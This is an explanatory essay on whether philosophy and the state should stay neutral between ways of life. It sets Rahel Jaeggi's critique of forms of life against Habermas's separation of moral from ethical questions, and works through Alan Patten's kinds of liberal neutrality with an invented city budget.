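# Ethical abstinence or moral dictatorship: the debate over neutrality between ways of life

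## What is the choice between ethical abstinence and moral dictatorship?

People in modern societies disagree about how to live, including about marriage, religion, work and raising children, and discussion does not end the disagreement. Political philosophers have long argued about whether the state should stay neutral between its citizens' ways of life. Many liberals think it should. The two most influential, John Rawls in the United States and Jürgen Habermas in Germany, think philosophy should also hold back. In their view, it can work out what people owe each other but should leave people to decide for themselves how to live. Critics call this attitude *ethical abstinence*, the policy of not judging ways of life as long as they violate no one's rights. Liberals fear that the alternative is *moral dictatorship*, the enforcement of one view of the good life on people who reject it.

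The expressions "ethical abstinence" and "moral dictatorship" both appear in Rahel Jaeggi's *Kritik von Lebensformen* (2014), published in English as *Critique of Forms of Life* (2018). Jaeggi teaches practical philosophy at the Humboldt University in Berlin and works in the tradition of critical theory, the school of social criticism led by Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno in Frankfurt. She dates philosophers' reluctance to judge ways of life to Kant, and says that most philosophers since him have assumed that philosophy can determine what is morally right but not what makes a life happy or good. Hans Arentshorst, in a review of the book, traces the political argument for neutrality back to Europe's wars of religion. He says it aims to neutralise conflicts that nobody can resolve and to protect individual autonomy against paternalism.

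### Three kinds of case

Jaeggi's introduction begins by contrasting matters of taste with moral matters. If somebody is seriously outraged that the person opposite is eating a banana or wearing red cowboy boots, the rest of us laugh. You can find bananas disgusting and still see that there is nothing to debate, because this is literally a matter of taste. But when we watch someone beat a child, we think we have good reasons for our outrage and a moral duty to step in.

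Jaeggi then turns to the cases that interest her, such as whether it is better to live in a nuclear family or with several partners, and whether a newly married couple should move in with one set of parents. She also asks about using the television as a babysitter, the spread of shopping malls, and a work ethic that treats a job as the main point of being alive. People take sides on all of these, sometimes fiercely. They find small families too isolated, large ones suffocating or marriage stuffy, or they call relationships with several partners an illusion. Jaeggi says the standing of such opinions is unclear. Perhaps giving reasons for them is as ridiculous as arguing against red cowboy boots, and everyone must decide for themselves. Or perhaps some answers are better than others, and one person can show another why.

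Jaeggi calls the subject of these disputes a *form of life*, or in everyday terms a way of life, meaning a shared, relatively stable set of social practices and attitudes. A family with children is the standard example. In her review of *Critique of Forms of Life*, Rahel Süß points out that collective habits shape family life, but so do political and economic conditions, such as whether there is any public childcare. This explains why Jaeggi does not treat the family as a private arrangement, since a couple who decide to have a child cannot decide by themselves what having one will involve.

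*Between forms of life and immanent criticism* (Simon Susen, 2022) distinguishes forms of life from lifestyles, habits and institutions. A form of life has to last, go deep enough for other practices to depend on it, and have a certain breadth and independence. Lifestyles come and go with fashion. One person can have a habit alone, but a form of life must be shared. Institutions have codified rules, while forms of life are less rigid and more informal. By these tests, wearing red cowboy boots is part of a lifestyle at most. Most people also live in several forms of life at once. Todd Hedrick's review of *Critique of Forms of Life* imagines a married former army doctor in a retirement community outside Dallas, who takes part in the Texan, military, professional, senior-citizen, suburban and bourgeois-family forms of life.

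The concept of a form of life is imprecise. An earlier review of the German edition of *Kritik von Lebensformen* objects that it is too vague, because Jaeggi does not make clear whether people's attitudes resist change, or their actions, or the link between the two. Her example of the way of life of Lower Franconia has puzzled at least one reader. The vagueness matters little for the nuclear family or the work ethic, which count as forms of life on any reading, but it matters more in borderline cases, where someone has to decide whether a practice is important enough to argue about at all.

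### Ethical questions and moral questions

That reader is Bernhard Laux, a Catholic social ethicist at the University of Regensburg. Laux (2017), in *Kann man (intime) Lebensformen bewerten?* ("Can one evaluate (intimate) forms of life?"), contrasts Jaeggi with Habermas, starting from a distinction of Habermas's that the whole debate relies on. "Ethical" and "moral" mean much the same in ordinary English, but Habermas separates them. An *ethical question* is about what life is good for me or for us. It concerns who I am and who I want to be, and I answer it from my own history and the traditions I grew up in. A *moral question* is about what everyone owes to everyone, whatever their idea of the good life. To answer it, I have to take the position of every person affected and ask whether all of them could live under the same rule. Habermas adds *pragmatic questions*, which are only about the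 means to a given goal.

Television can raise all three kinds of question. Whether an hour of cartoons gives a tired parent time to cook is a pragmatic question, and whether this is the kind of family we want to be is an ethical one. If the child spends whole days in front of the screen and nobody speaks to it, the question becomes moral, because a child has claims on its parents that do not depend on their taste in family life. The middle cases are difficult largely because they mix these questions. People use moral language when their objection is ethical, and sometimes they insist that everyone must choose for themselves when someone is really being injured.

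The line between ethics and morality also moves over time. Some parents once defended beating their children as their own affair. Jaeggi now uses it as an example of a plain moral wrong, but Laux points out that German society argued long and hard before the law ruled out corporal punishment. Jaeggi and Habermas disagree about whether anyone can draw the line without already relying on some way of life.

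A *conception of the good* is a person's or group's view of what makes a life worth living. A devout family and a pair of ambitious surgeons may have quite different conceptions of the good yet obey the same laws. *Value pluralism* is the claim that there are several real values that conflict and cannot all be ranked on one scale. This is a stronger claim than the observation that people disagree, because citizens could disagree about how to live simply because most of them are wrong. The value pluralist thinks they might still disagree even if none of them had made a mistake.

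### The dilemma

Laux writes in the abstract of *Kann man (intime) Lebensformen bewerten?* that anyone who wants to evaluate forms of life seems to face an unpleasant choice between practising ethical abstinence, which means giving up critical reflection, and applying one particular ethical standard to everyone, which risks going as far as a "Sittendiktatur" (moral dictatorship).

*Sitten* are a community's customs, manners and morals, its settled sense of what is done and not done. A *Sittendiktatur* is a dictatorship over these. The English edition of Jaeggi's book translates this as "moral dictatorship", and Laux's own English abstract uses "morality police". Both translations can mislead a reader who has just learned Habermas's distinction between moral norms, which everybody owes to everybody, and ethical views about a life well lived. A law against beating children enforces a moral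 norm, and no liberal objects to it. A Sittendiktatur enforces one group's *ethical* view as if it were a moral norm. Laux regards a Sittendiktatur, with its own guardians of morals, as the extreme case of making a conception of the good binding, above all in law.

Ethical abstinence has distinguished defenders, while moral dictatorship figures in the argument as a danger. Jaeggi puts the word Sittendiktatur (moral dictatorship) in quotation marks and calls it "feared". The fear still makes abstinence look like the only decent option, whatever its drawbacks.

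Philosophers have raised the same dilemma about the social critic as about the state. James William Santos (2021), in *Genealogy as Immanent Criticism of Forms of Life*, reports a question from Axel Honneth, a leading critical theorist of the generation after Habermas. Honneth asks whether we have to settle for weak criticism, which never leaves its local context, because any stronger kind risks paternalism or even despotism. His question suggests that even a critic with no power can apparently face the dilemma.

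### Why Jaeggi thinks she escapes it

Jaeggi rejects abstinence because she thinks nobody manages it. Every society, even one committed to letting many ways of life flourish, has already answered the question of how to live, at least implicitly. Her example is the German disputes over childcare and over maintenance between spouses. She suggests they become so heated partly because the old model of the housewife and full-time mother is losing ground, while the law and public money support families in which both parents work. She concedes that one can defend these changes with good reason as mere equal treatment. But if politics shapes ways of life anyway, declining to discuss them leaves them in what she calls a "black box", where we can complain about the effects but never examine the mechanism. We also start to treat as given something that people have made and could change. In her 2005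 essay *No Individual Can Resist*, she had already found a similar thought in Adorno, whom she reads as holding that nothing escapes criticism merely because it is private.

She wants to criticise ways of life, and in her preface she gives several arguments that this is not the first step towards moral dictatorship (Sittendiktatur), some stronger than others.

Her first answer is modesty. Her criticism starts from the many defects of our own and other people's forms of life, not from a single correct one. She borrows a remark from the American philosopher Hilary Putnam, who said our problem is that we do not know even one best way of life, not that we have to choose among several. Second, she looks for the points at which existing forms of life fail and run into crisis, rather than designing the right life in the abstract. Third, the critic does not speak as an outside authority, because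 the criticism begins from troubles people already have with their own practices, and the critic's own way of life is open to the same treatment. (Her later chapters discuss how such criticism gets its standards.) The resulting criticism should be neither abstinent nor paternalistic. She thinks people can argue about ways of life with reasons, even though these reasons will never be so conclusive that everyone has to accept them.

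This argument is persuasive against a moral dictator who wants to impose an ideal way of life, but less persuasive against one who only wants to ban bad ones. A government could admit that it knows as little about the best way of life as Putnam does, yet still conclude that households with several partners work badly and forbid them. If Jaeggi's criticism does not lead to moral dictatorship, that must be largely because of what she does with it, and the dilemma as stated is too crude to help here.

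### Three places to abstain

"Abstinence" can mean at least three things. A philosopher can decline to judge a form of life, citizens can decline to make it an explicit subject of public discussion, and a legislature can decline to enforce a judgement about it by law. The dilemma treats these as one decision, so that anyone who judges a form of life is already partly committed to enforcing that judgement.

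A woman might believe, after careful thought, that households of several consenting adult partners can rarely deliver the equal affection they promise. She might write this in a newspaper and debate it with people who live that way, but vote against a party's proposal to punish them because they have harmed no one and the choice is theirs. She abstains only at the level of law. Her neighbour, a philosopher, thinks that philosophy cannot settle whether one partner is better than three. He still wants a public debate, because children live in some of these households and nobody has thought about what happens when the adults separate. He abstains in his philosophical work but not in public debate, and like her he neither stays silent nor dictates how others should live.

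If the answer at each level (philosophical judgement, public debate and legal enforcement) is either yes or no, there are eight possible positions. One is silence at every level. Four involve enforcement, and only those come anywhere near a moral dictatorship (Sittendiktatur). The other three are to judge forms of life without debating them in public, to debate them in public without a philosophical verdict, and to do both without legal enforcement. The dilemma leaves out these three, and Jaeggi and Habermas both belong among them. On Laux's reading, Habermas keeps philosophy out of ethical judgement but wants a lively public debate, while Jaeggi wants both the judgement and the debate. Neither would outlaw a form of life merely because it is ethically disappointing, so Laux expects the two theories to lead to much the same politics.

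The law can support a form of life as well as prohibit it, however, and Laux asks for a different justification for each. Prohibition is justified only if somebody's rights are violated. When the state creates a legal institution such as marriage, or pays for nurseries, it inevitably makes ethical judgments, but it must still treat comparable ways of life fairly. So the woman who votes against punishing her neighbours could still either support or oppose letting three people marry.

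A moral wrong does not automatically justify legal intervention either. Laux gives the example of a broken promise of fidelity. He considers it a moral matter because one person has let down another who had a claim on them, but he thinks it would be wrong for the state to punish it. Some moral conflicts are for the people involved to resolve. The boundary between ethics and morality therefore does not determine where the law may intervene.

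Laux's main complaint about Jaeggi is that she starts out by ignoring these levels. Within a few sentences, her preface moves from philosophers who no longer discuss the content of the good life, to a state that tries to stay neutral, to a world in which ways of life have become private preferences that nobody can argue about any more. Laux objects that philosophical abstinence is different from making a question private. He says equating them is unfair, above all to Habermas, a theorist of the public sphere who never restricted public debate to moral questions. Habermas wants families to be protected from state prying, but he also wants the strains of family life, such as the division of roles between men and women, to be discussed publicly. Laux acknowledges that Jaeggi separates philosophical from political debate later in the book, though he finds her account of how they relate rather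 vague.

The complaint is right about the preface, and it also applies to Arentshorst, whose summary of the liberals for English readers has them "privatizing the question of the good life". But it does not answer Jaeggi's worry. She knows that people discuss forms of life in public, and names talk shows in a footnote as the favourite place for it. She doubts whether the reasons they exchange can count for anything if philosophy has declared in advance that such questions have no rational answer. Laux himself grants ethical arguments only limited force between people with different outlooks. They can make a way of life intelligible, even attractive, to an outsider, but they cannot compel agreement.

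Laux also concludes that Jaeggi's own position is "ethically abstinent", because she ultimately judges forms of life by whether people can freely shape and change them together. He regards that freedom as a moral standard rather than another picture of the good life. If he is right, Jaeggi, the best-known opponent of ethical abstinence, practises a version of it, and she and Habermas disagree about how many of the arguments for and against a way of life can count as reasons for someone who does not already share it.

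## Can questions of justice be separated from questions of the good life?

Habermas thought questions of justice could be separated from questions of the good life, and his case for abstinence depends on it. He was still defending the separation at 90, in a Frankfurt lecture published in English as *Once again* (2021). He died in March 2026 (NPR, *Acclaimed 20th century philosopher Jürgen Habermas dies at 96*, 2026).

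### Three uses of practical reason

Habermas distinguishes pragmatic, ethical and moral questions by whose point of view we take in answering them and by how far the answers bind. Suppose a woman's father can no longer live alone.

If she has already decided that her father will stay in his own house, and wonders whether he needs a stairlift or a carer in the mornings, her question is pragmatic. Facts settle it, and the answer binds her only as long as she keeps that goal. Laux adds in *Kann man (intime) Lebensformen bewerten?* that to reason pragmatically, you must specify what would count as solving the problem, not just recognize that you have one. "Dad can't cope" leaves open whether the family wants him safe or independent.

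She may also wonder whether to give up her job in another city and move back. This is an ethical question, and she asks it in the first person, as "I", or as "we" if the family decides together. Her answer may be absolute for her, in that she could not live with herself if she stayed away. But a colleague with an equally frail father may decide otherwise without making a mistake.

Now suppose she and her brother plan to leave all the care to their sister because they think caring is women's work. Whether they may do this is a moral question, so her sister's and her father's points of view count as much as her own. If the arrangement is unjust, it remains so whatever any of them wants from life.

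People can still bring others to share their ethical views. Laux quotes the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor, who thinks I can win you over to my picture of the good by putting into words something you already half believe, or by describing my view so well that you make it your own. Taylor considers the language of poets and novelists right for this. Habermas agreed that eloquence can let other people experience a vision of the good, but he denied that this justifies it.

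### The test for moral norms

Kant's test for a moral rule was whether I could will that everyone act on it, and I can apply that test alone. Habermas turned it into a test that people apply together through discussion. In a passage that Blunden (2003) quotes, Habermas says that a norm is valid only if everyone it concerns could agree to it as a participant in a practical discourse, a discussion in which people give reasons for and against the norm. Each participant also tests the norm from their own understanding of themselves and the world.

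In some families, everyone may once have accepted without complaint the rule that an unmarried daughter looks after her parents, but that is not enough for the rule to pass the test. The participants must put themselves in each other's place and give way only to better arguments. The brother finds the rule convenient, but that gives his sister no reason to accept it. If he says that women are made for caring, she can reply that she doesn't understand her life that way, and any further reason he could offer would assume his own picture of women. A rule that all the children share the burden according to their means is much more likely to pass.

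No real discussion includes everyone affected. In *Once again*, Habermas treats full inclusion as a counterfactual assumption that participants must keep in mind, because it reminds them that their answer may be wrong.

His case for abstinence starts from the test that a norm can bind everyone only if everyone affected could accept the reasons for it. Ethical reasons, however, get their force from a particular life history or tradition, and citizens of a modern society do not all share one. Nobody can claim to rank the traditions from a standpoint above them all. Habermas (1998) argued that once people stop treating a God's-eye view as an authority, moral commands lose their religious and metaphysical foundation, and the idea of acting rightly becomes separated from the idea of a good or godly life. So an ethical conclusion cannot normally bind everyone. A philosopher is supposed to give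 reasons that hold for any reasonable person. He can explain what kind of question the daughter faces when she thinks about moving home, but if he tells her what to do, he is speaking as a son or a Catholic, and his philosophy gives him no special authority.

Habermas also objected that Hegel made the philosopher the final judge of the arrangements in which citizens may feel at home. He thought citizens themselves, rather than "philosophers who supposedly know better", should decide whether a claim of justice should ever give way to the needs of social cohesion. He gave philosophers a similarly modest role in moral questions, where they explain the test and the people affected have to carry it out.

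The last step of the argument is the weakest. If ethical reasons cannot bind everyone, a philosopher should not present an ethical verdict as binding, but it doesn't follow that she should have no verdict. Doctors and novelists give advice that nobody has to accept, and some of it is good. To rule out even non-binding verdicts, Habermas must also claim that philosophy has nothing useful to contribute to ethical questions except arguments that ought to convince everyone.

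### Sorting the dispute over same-sex couples

Germany created registered partnerships for same-sex couples in 2001 and opened marriage to them in 2017. Laux's article dates from earlier that year, when people were still arguing about the couples' legal position and their right to adopt. Jaeggi sees a conflict of values within Western societies behind the legal dispute. Habermas's scheme can separate much, but not all, of that conflict from the question of rights.

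Laux's moral minimum for any couple is that both people enter and stay in the relationship freely, without violence, and have equal rights and freedom within it. Whether a couple meets this standard doesn't depend on the partners' sex, so a husband and wife can fail it while two men meet it.

The part of the dispute that concerns the law is moral. If the law protects a widow's inheritance but treats a man as a stranger to the partner he lived with for thirty years, he can demand a reason that he could accept, and "your kind of love is worth less" is not one. This part also includes the pragmatic question of whether a private contract could replace marriage. Laux thinks it could not, partly because a contract does not bind third parties as marriage does.

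Adoption is also a moral matter, because children neither choose their family nor have an equal say in shaping it. Some people oppose adoption by same-sex couples because they think the children do worse, and evidence can show whether they are right. Others oppose it because they think a proper family has a mother and a father. That is an ethical view of the family, and they can't expect a couple who reject it to give up a right because of it.

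The purpose of marriage is an ethical question. Romantics see marriage as the expression of a feeling, while others see it as a contract between two independent people who exchange rights and duties. Laux reports Hegel's view that both miss something, because marriage gives love a lasting form that does not depend on the couple's passing feelings. Catholic teaching gives marriage several purposes. In 2013, Germany's Protestant church published guidance that no longer treated marriage as the only possible form of partnership for Christians and focused instead on the quality of the relationship. Protestants can argue about that guidance from scripture and a shared history, and some may change their minds, but an atheist who follows the discussion with interest is not bound by its conclusion.

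Questions of justice become harder to separate from questions of the good life when equality is at issue. Laux's requirement that the law treat *comparable* ways of life fairly leaves open which ones are comparable. Whether same-sex and opposite-sex couples are comparable seems to depend on what marriage is for. If it exists so that two people can look after each other, a same-sex couple is in the same position as any other. Someone who thinks it exists to join a man and a woman in having children will see a relevant difference. Germany's constitution does not settle this. Laux points out that it protects marriage and the family without defining them and leaves their shape to society's understanding.

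A liberal can reasonably reply that the law already let couples marry who were too old to have children or did not want any, so it could not consistently turn two women away because they would not conceive together. This argument relies only on the purposes the law already served, so nobody has to decide what marriage is ultimately for. But those purposes also express an idea of marriage that people have not always held.

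Which questions count as moral and which as ethical has also changed over time. German criminal law once punished sex between men as an offence against public morality. Laux discusses the legal scholar Ulrike Lembke, who describes how the law stopped protecting public morality and turned "offences against morality" into "offences against sexual self-determination". Sex between consenting adults became their own business, so what had counted as a moral wrong was now an ethical choice. Same-sex couples then asked the state to recognise them, which they presented as a moral claim to equal treatment. Registered partnership gave them many of the rights of marriage but not the name. One could defend this by saying that the rights were a moral matter and the name an ethical one. That defence became harder to sustain as the rights converged, because a separate name for much the same thing can look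 like a mark of lower standing.

Habermas's test offers one explanation of these changes. The old rules seemed justified while the people they hurt had no real part in the discussion, and failed the test once those people could object. Another explanation is that ideas of marriage may have changed first, and the two kinds of couple came to look comparable once people thought of marriage mainly as companionship. Probably both happened. To the extent that the second did, people had to change their ethical view of marriage before they could reach the moral conclusion.

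### Where the line comes from

Jaeggi objects, as Deines (2014) explains in *Kritik und Metakritik von Lebensformen*, that the liberal boundary between public and private is itself ethical, because it belongs to particular ways of life and changes with them. People negotiate over it all the time. If we call the result private, we hide the negotiation from public view, and ethical abstinence becomes ideological because it protects an arrangement by concealing that it is one.

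This objection confuses the line between moral and ethical questions with the line between public and private ones. Beating a child was morally wrong even when parents could claim it was a private matter, and critics could use that moral claim to change what counted as private. So the fact that the line between public and private moves does not show that the line between moral and ethical questions is merely a local custom.

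Laux accepts that the moral boundary has a history too. People need to distinguish what is good from what is owed only when they begin to disagree. While they all take a tradition for granted, they learn both from it. In *Once again* Habermas goes further and concedes to Hegel that people behave morally with any reliability only where they share ways of life and have some basic trust in each other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas (1929—2026)* likewise reports that he thought democracy needs a civic solidarity rooted partly in a shared "ethical" pattern of life. But he denied that this makes the shared way of life the final standard of justice, since citizens could then not condemn the basic economic or political arrangements of their own society as unjust.

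That is a good reply to anyone who infers from the line's history that it is arbitrary, but it is less convincing as a defence of the line's neutrality. The test requires people to treat one another as equals and to let arguments decide. A father who believes that elders should choose for the young fails the test because he rejects these terms, not because he reasons badly. Habermas therefore needs a reason to accept them that does more than describe how modern people like to live.

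### What silence leaves in the dark

Jaeggi borrows Taylor's phrase "extra-philosophical darkness" for where our practices end up if philosophers refuse to examine them. The worry about the "black box" is the same.

This bleak picture is partly exaggerated. Laux notes that plenty of philosophers, including Taylor himself, Martha Nussbaum and Judith Butler, have not abstained from questions of the good life. Habermas also wanted citizens to go on discussing family life, so the harder question is whether ordinary discussion is enough.

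Laux describes a case from the work of the sociologist Cornelia Koppetsch, who studied how couples divide housework. One couple believed firmly in equality and in sharing the chores, yet the woman did all the laundry. They explained this by her unusually high standards, so the extra work counted as her personal preference. She got nothing in return for it, not even thanks, and both could go on believing that they shared the chores equally. Talking about housework, as they evidently had, had helped to hide the problem.

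Jaeggi could use this against Habermas, but his defenders can reply that it took a sociologist to see through the couple's story, and that she exposed an inequality, which an abstinent philosopher may criticise like anyone else. This reply does not address Koppetsch's further finding that couples try to live by two ideals at once. One is love, in which you give without counting, and the other is partnership, in which giving and taking should balance. If you insist too much on equality you can damage the relationship, and if you give too freely you can lose your independence. Fairness rules out some ways of living with this tension but leaves many others open. A philosopher who has thought hard about gifts, dependence and freedom might well help people choose among them, even if she can't prove that they must agree. Habermas's rule excludes this kind of help, and his argument about binding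 norms does not show that it is worthless.

### Housing, childcare and working hours

Jaeggi's other objection is about institutions. In her essay on Adorno, she argues that capitalism shapes people's relations to themselves and the world before they form any idea of the good life. The claim is sweeping, but everyday examples show what she means. If a city builds only small flats, three generations will find it hard to live together, whatever the planners think of such households. When nurseries close at noon, one parent usually has to be at home by then. An employer who expects people to answer messages at ten in the evening changes their family life without holding any opinion about it. Nor can a government avoid influencing how people live by doing nothing, because public money and space are limited and, as Deines observes, different ways of life compete for them. Lembke makes a similar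 point about sex, which she thinks the state's withdrawal has left open to commerce.

Laux largely concedes this, and his examples go further than Jaeggi's. German parents can draw two extra months of parental allowance, known as the "fathers' months", if both of them take leave. Laux says these months are meant to strengthen or even bring about a change in family life, as well as respond to one. The state is plainly taking sides here, and he thinks it may, because the measure serves equality between men and women, a moral aim that the constitution also requires. He asks only that such policies leave room for families with different priorities. A childcare system designed solely to get both parents into full-time work would not do this, and he wants some relief for parents who would rather work less.

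So a moral reason can support a policy that also changes how people live. This preserves the distinction between justice and the good life, but it does not justify keeping quiet about the good life. Suppose two childcare policies are equally fair to men, women and children, but one gives parents more time at home and the other gives them better careers. The legislature has to choose between them on grounds other than justice. Habermas would leave the choice to public debate, where ethical arguments are welcome. Jaeggi's objection shows that such debates are unavoidable and that their results bind the people who lose them. There seems to be no good reason for philosophers alone to stay out of these debates.

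### The exception for genetic enhancement

In *The Future of Human Nature* (German 2001, English 2003), Habermas defends philosophers' abstinence from judging ways of life, but argues that they must take a position on one case. Parents might one day choose their children's genes to make them more musical or better at mathematics. He does not object in principle to preventing a terrible disease this way, because we can reasonably assume that the future child would agree. We can't assume this about musical talent, since she may want a quite different life.

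The usual moral argument is hard to apply when parents alter an embryo's genes, because an embryo cannot take part in a discussion and Habermas did not think that an early embryo already has the full rights of a person. He considered instead the adult it would become. A daughter whose parents push her towards the violin can rebel and argue with them about it for years. If they altered her genes to serve that ambition, she has no comparable way to respond. Habermas feared that she might no longer see herself as the sole author of her life, or as the equal of the people who had designed her.

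Habermas answered the objection that nobody chooses their own genes by saying that ordinarily nobody else chooses them for us either, and he thought our sense of freedom depends partly on this. How a designed child would feel is an empirical question, and she might be untroubled or glad of the talent. His argument is stronger about the relationship between parents and child, because the parents would have made a lasting decision about her that she could never make about them.

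Habermas concluded that the issue concerns the ethical self-understanding of the human species. Moral argument presupposes people who regard themselves and one another as free and equal. If we stopped seeing ourselves this way, we would give up the whole practice of holding each other to moral norms. Moral norms alone can't rule this out, because the question of why we should go on living morally at all is not a moral one. Habermas thought it was an ethical question, and that philosophy could not avoid taking a position on it.

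In this book, Habermas argued that philosophy itself had to take a stand, and did not merely give his opinion as a citizen. That makes the exception hard to explain as politics, even though Verovšek (2026), in *Habermas's Gaza Misjudgment Does Not Doom His Legacy*, lists genetic engineering among the issues on which Habermas commented publicly and says that he tried to keep his research separate from his interventions.

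His best defence is that the exception is consistent with the reason for the rule. Philosophers should abstain from ethical questions because the answers depend on traditions that people do not share, but this question concerns something that everyone who argues about morality already presupposes. The exception is also narrow. Most people whose upbringing or work limits their freedom can complain about it, so the ordinary moral test applies to them. The designed child is different because others made the decision before she existed, and nobody can reverse it.

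Jaeggi also mentions genetic engineering, but as one of many situations in which people suddenly have to debate ethical principles they had never questioned. Her view seems more natural. People disagree about enhancement as they do about marriage, and some parents would see giving their child a talent for mathematics as an act of love. If philosophers may defend one view of what human beings are despite this disagreement, because morality depends on it, they may also ask whether a certain working week or kind of family makes it harder for people to see themselves as free and equal. Habermas could reply that these threats are less serious and easier to reverse, but that is a difference of degree, and he would need ethical judgement to decide where to draw the line.

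The rule can still serve as advice to philosophers not to prescribe how people should handle marriage or careers. But the exception weakens the claim that justice can be entirely separate from any picture of a good human life. Habermas came to base morality on a view of ourselves as authors of our own lives, and he wrote the book because he feared that people might give up that view.

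## What does it mean for a state to be neutral between ways of life?

Liberals who want the state to stay neutral between ways of life mean different things by neutrality. Collis Tahzib (2019), in *Essays on Neutrality, Perfectionism, and Public Reason Liberalism*, describes how the argument often goes wrong. Critics say that neutrality is an illusion because any political arrangement helps some ways of life more than others, and liberals answer that they only ever meant neutrality in the reasons for a policy. Jaeggi, one of these critics, describes her project in an essay for the German magazine *polar* as partly a critique of ideology, aimed at the liberal idea that institutions can and should be neutral between forms of life. Whether she is right depends on which kind of neutrality liberals claim.

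The differences are easier to see in an invented city of 100,000 residents. The city has collected €10 from each resident, €1 million in all, to spend on leisure. Of the residents, 70,000 want sports grounds, 30,000 want a theatre, and nobody wants both. Decent sports grounds would cost €400,000 and a theatre €600,000.

### Effect, aim, justification and treatment

The political theorist Alan Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), gives definitions of four kinds of neutrality.

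A policy violates *neutrality of effect* if, compared with an appropriate baseline, it makes one conception of the good more or less successful and the state does not change the success of rival conceptions to the same degree. Success can mean how popular a conception is or how easy it is to live by.

*Neutrality of aim* forbids the state from adopting a policy in order to make a particular conception of the good more or less successful. Councillors violate it when they fund a theatre to turn more residents into theatregoers, even if no one attends.

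*Neutrality of justification* means that the state may not base a policy on a judgement about the value of a particular conception of the good. An essay in The New York Review of Books gives the example of a life that includes reading pornography. We may privately think what we like of such a life, but our opinion of it cannot justify a law.

A policy can be neutral in its justification but not in its aim, or the reverse. Suppose the councillors want more people at the theatre only because theatregoers eat in local restaurants. They aim to make theatregoing more successful, but their reason has nothing to do with whether plays are worth watching. Or suppose they refuse to pay for sports grounds because they think kicking a ball about is a waste of a life, and therefore of public money. They are not trying to make sport less successful, since they don't mind if people go on playing. But they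 have based the decision on a low opinion of it.

*Neutrality of treatment* is Patten's own proposal. The state violates it when its policies accommodate some conceptions of the good more than others, whatever effects those policies have. If the state taxes the goods used in one way of life at 15 per cent and those used in a rival at 25 per cent, it treats them unequally, even if no official prefers either and nobody changes their habits. An authority that opens a field to any team sport treats softball and cricket players equally, even if there are too few cricketers for a game.

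According to *Rawls's Public Reason and American Society*, Rawls said in *Political Liberalism* that his theory of justice was neutral in aim but not in effect or procedure. A fully neutral procedure would derive principles of justice from a starting point that favoured nobody's values. Rawls started from the "original position", an imagined choice of principles by people who do not know their place in society or their conception of the good. Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that this starting point already assumes an individualistic ideal, in which the best anyone can hope for is to follow their own path without interference.

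### Dividing the million

The city has at least four ways to use the money without simply ignoring one group.

| What the city does | Sport | Theatre | Neutral in effect? | Neutral in treatment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives each pursuit the same | €500,000 (about €7 a head) | €500,000 (about €17 a head) | No, the theatre is €100,000 short | Yes, if we compare pursuits |
| Spends the same on each resident | €700,000 (€10 a head) | €300,000 (€10 a head) | No, the theatre gets half of what it needs | Yes, if we compare residents |
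| Pays what each pursuit costs | €400,000 (about €6 a head) | €600,000 (€20 a head) | Yes, compared with a city that has neither | Yes, if we compare facilities |
| Spends nothing and returns the money | €10 back to each person | €10 back to each person | No, sport is cheaper per person | Yes, if the same rules for everyone are enough |

The table leaves out aim and justification because both depend on why the councillors choose a policy. The councillors might split the money in half to avoid an argument, which is a neutral reason, or because they think theatregoers are more cultivated and deserve more per head, which is not.

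The councillors could give the whole million to sport and still be neutral in both aim and justification. Suppose they have no opinion about which pursuit is better and don't want anyone to give up the theatre, but think residents will obey the council more readily if it is associated with the majority's favourite pastime. Patten makes this objection using the example of an established church. Legislators may establish the majority's religion without thinking it true, because they expect this to give the state more authority. Their aim and justification are then neutral, yet the state has plainly preferred one religion. Neutrality of treatment explains what is wrong with the council's decision, because the theatregoers have paid €300,000 and received nothing, which is unequal treatment by any reasonable unit of comparison.

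It is less helpful in choosing among the four rows. Patten illustrates equal inputs with a philanthropist who gives two projects the same sum, which suggests splitting the million in half. But he also describes three strategies for treating people neutrally, and they point to different rows. In *privatisation*, the state sets general rules and otherwise leaves people to pursue their own interests, so the city would return the money. In *generic entanglement*, the state provides something useful to almost everyone. A €10 voucher for any leisure club would come close, and it would mean equal spending per resident. In *evenhandedness*, a city that builds a skateboard park does its best to provide comparable rinks, pools and squash courts for people with other tastes. That suggests a complete facility for each group, whatever it costs.

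Patten also relies on a principle that Rawls took from the theory of taxation, that people should pay for optional public goods in proportion to the benefit they receive. If the state splits spending equally between pursuits, a sports player and a theatregoer each pay €10, but the player gets back about €7 and the theatregoer about €17. The principle therefore supports equal spending per resident, contrary to the example of the philanthropist. Patten calls privatisation the purest strategy, but he accepts that a state may have good reason to use the others, and that intentions or effects might help it decide. If so, neutrality of treatment cannot entirely replace the older kinds.

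Another difficulty with spending equally on each pursuit is deciding what counts as one pursuit. If the state divides €1 million equally between sport and theatre, theatre gets €500,000. If it counts football, tennis, swimming and athletics as separate pursuits, theatre gets only €200,000, even though nobody's tastes have changed.

### Why most liberals reject neutrality of effect

Tahzib finds that almost everyone in the debate rejects neutrality of effect, usually by one short argument. Neutrality of effect would require the state to avoid giving any conception of the good an advantage over another. But every law affects different conceptions differently, so no state could be neutral in this sense.

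This is too quick, because it only shows that perfect neutrality of effect is impossible. A city that funds both pursuits is still closer to it than one that funds only sport. Tahzib himself thinks neutrality is a matter of degree and that effects are one part of it, along with justifications and intentions. (He is a perfectionist, so he offers this as the best account of an ideal that he does not share.)

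A better argument is that we should not want equal effects even where we could have them. Patten draws it from Will Kymlicka's *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality* (1989) and Richard Arneson's *Liberal neutrality on the good* (2003). Freedom of religion and association makes it harder for a dull or unpopular way of life to survive, because its members can leave. A fair distribution of income makes life harder for people with expensive tastes. Few liberals think the state owes compensation in either case. To make ways of life equally popular, the state would have to support every sect whose young people had stopped believing in it.

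The softball and cricket example supports the same conclusion. Most people would agree with Patten that the authority does not take sides by opening the field to everyone, and that it need not recruit cricketers to make both games do equally well. But he considers a reply that deserves more weight than it usually gets. If someone watches a bully beat up a weaker person and does nothing, it is odd to call that "not taking sides". Similarly, a state that gives everyone the same rules sometimes just preserves an advantage one group already has. Whether it is doing so depends on how the group got its advantage, which is irrelevant to neutrality of effect.

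### Equal compared with what?

Whether a policy is neutral in effect can depend on which "appropriate baseline" it is compared with. If the city pays exactly what each pursuit costs, everyone gets what they want, and the policy looks neutral compared with having neither facility. But if the city had returned the money instead, the sports players could have built their grounds for about €6 each and kept the other €4, while the theatregoers' refunds would have paid for only half a theatre. Compared with a refund, then, the policy gives theatregoers a theatre and costs sports players €4 each.

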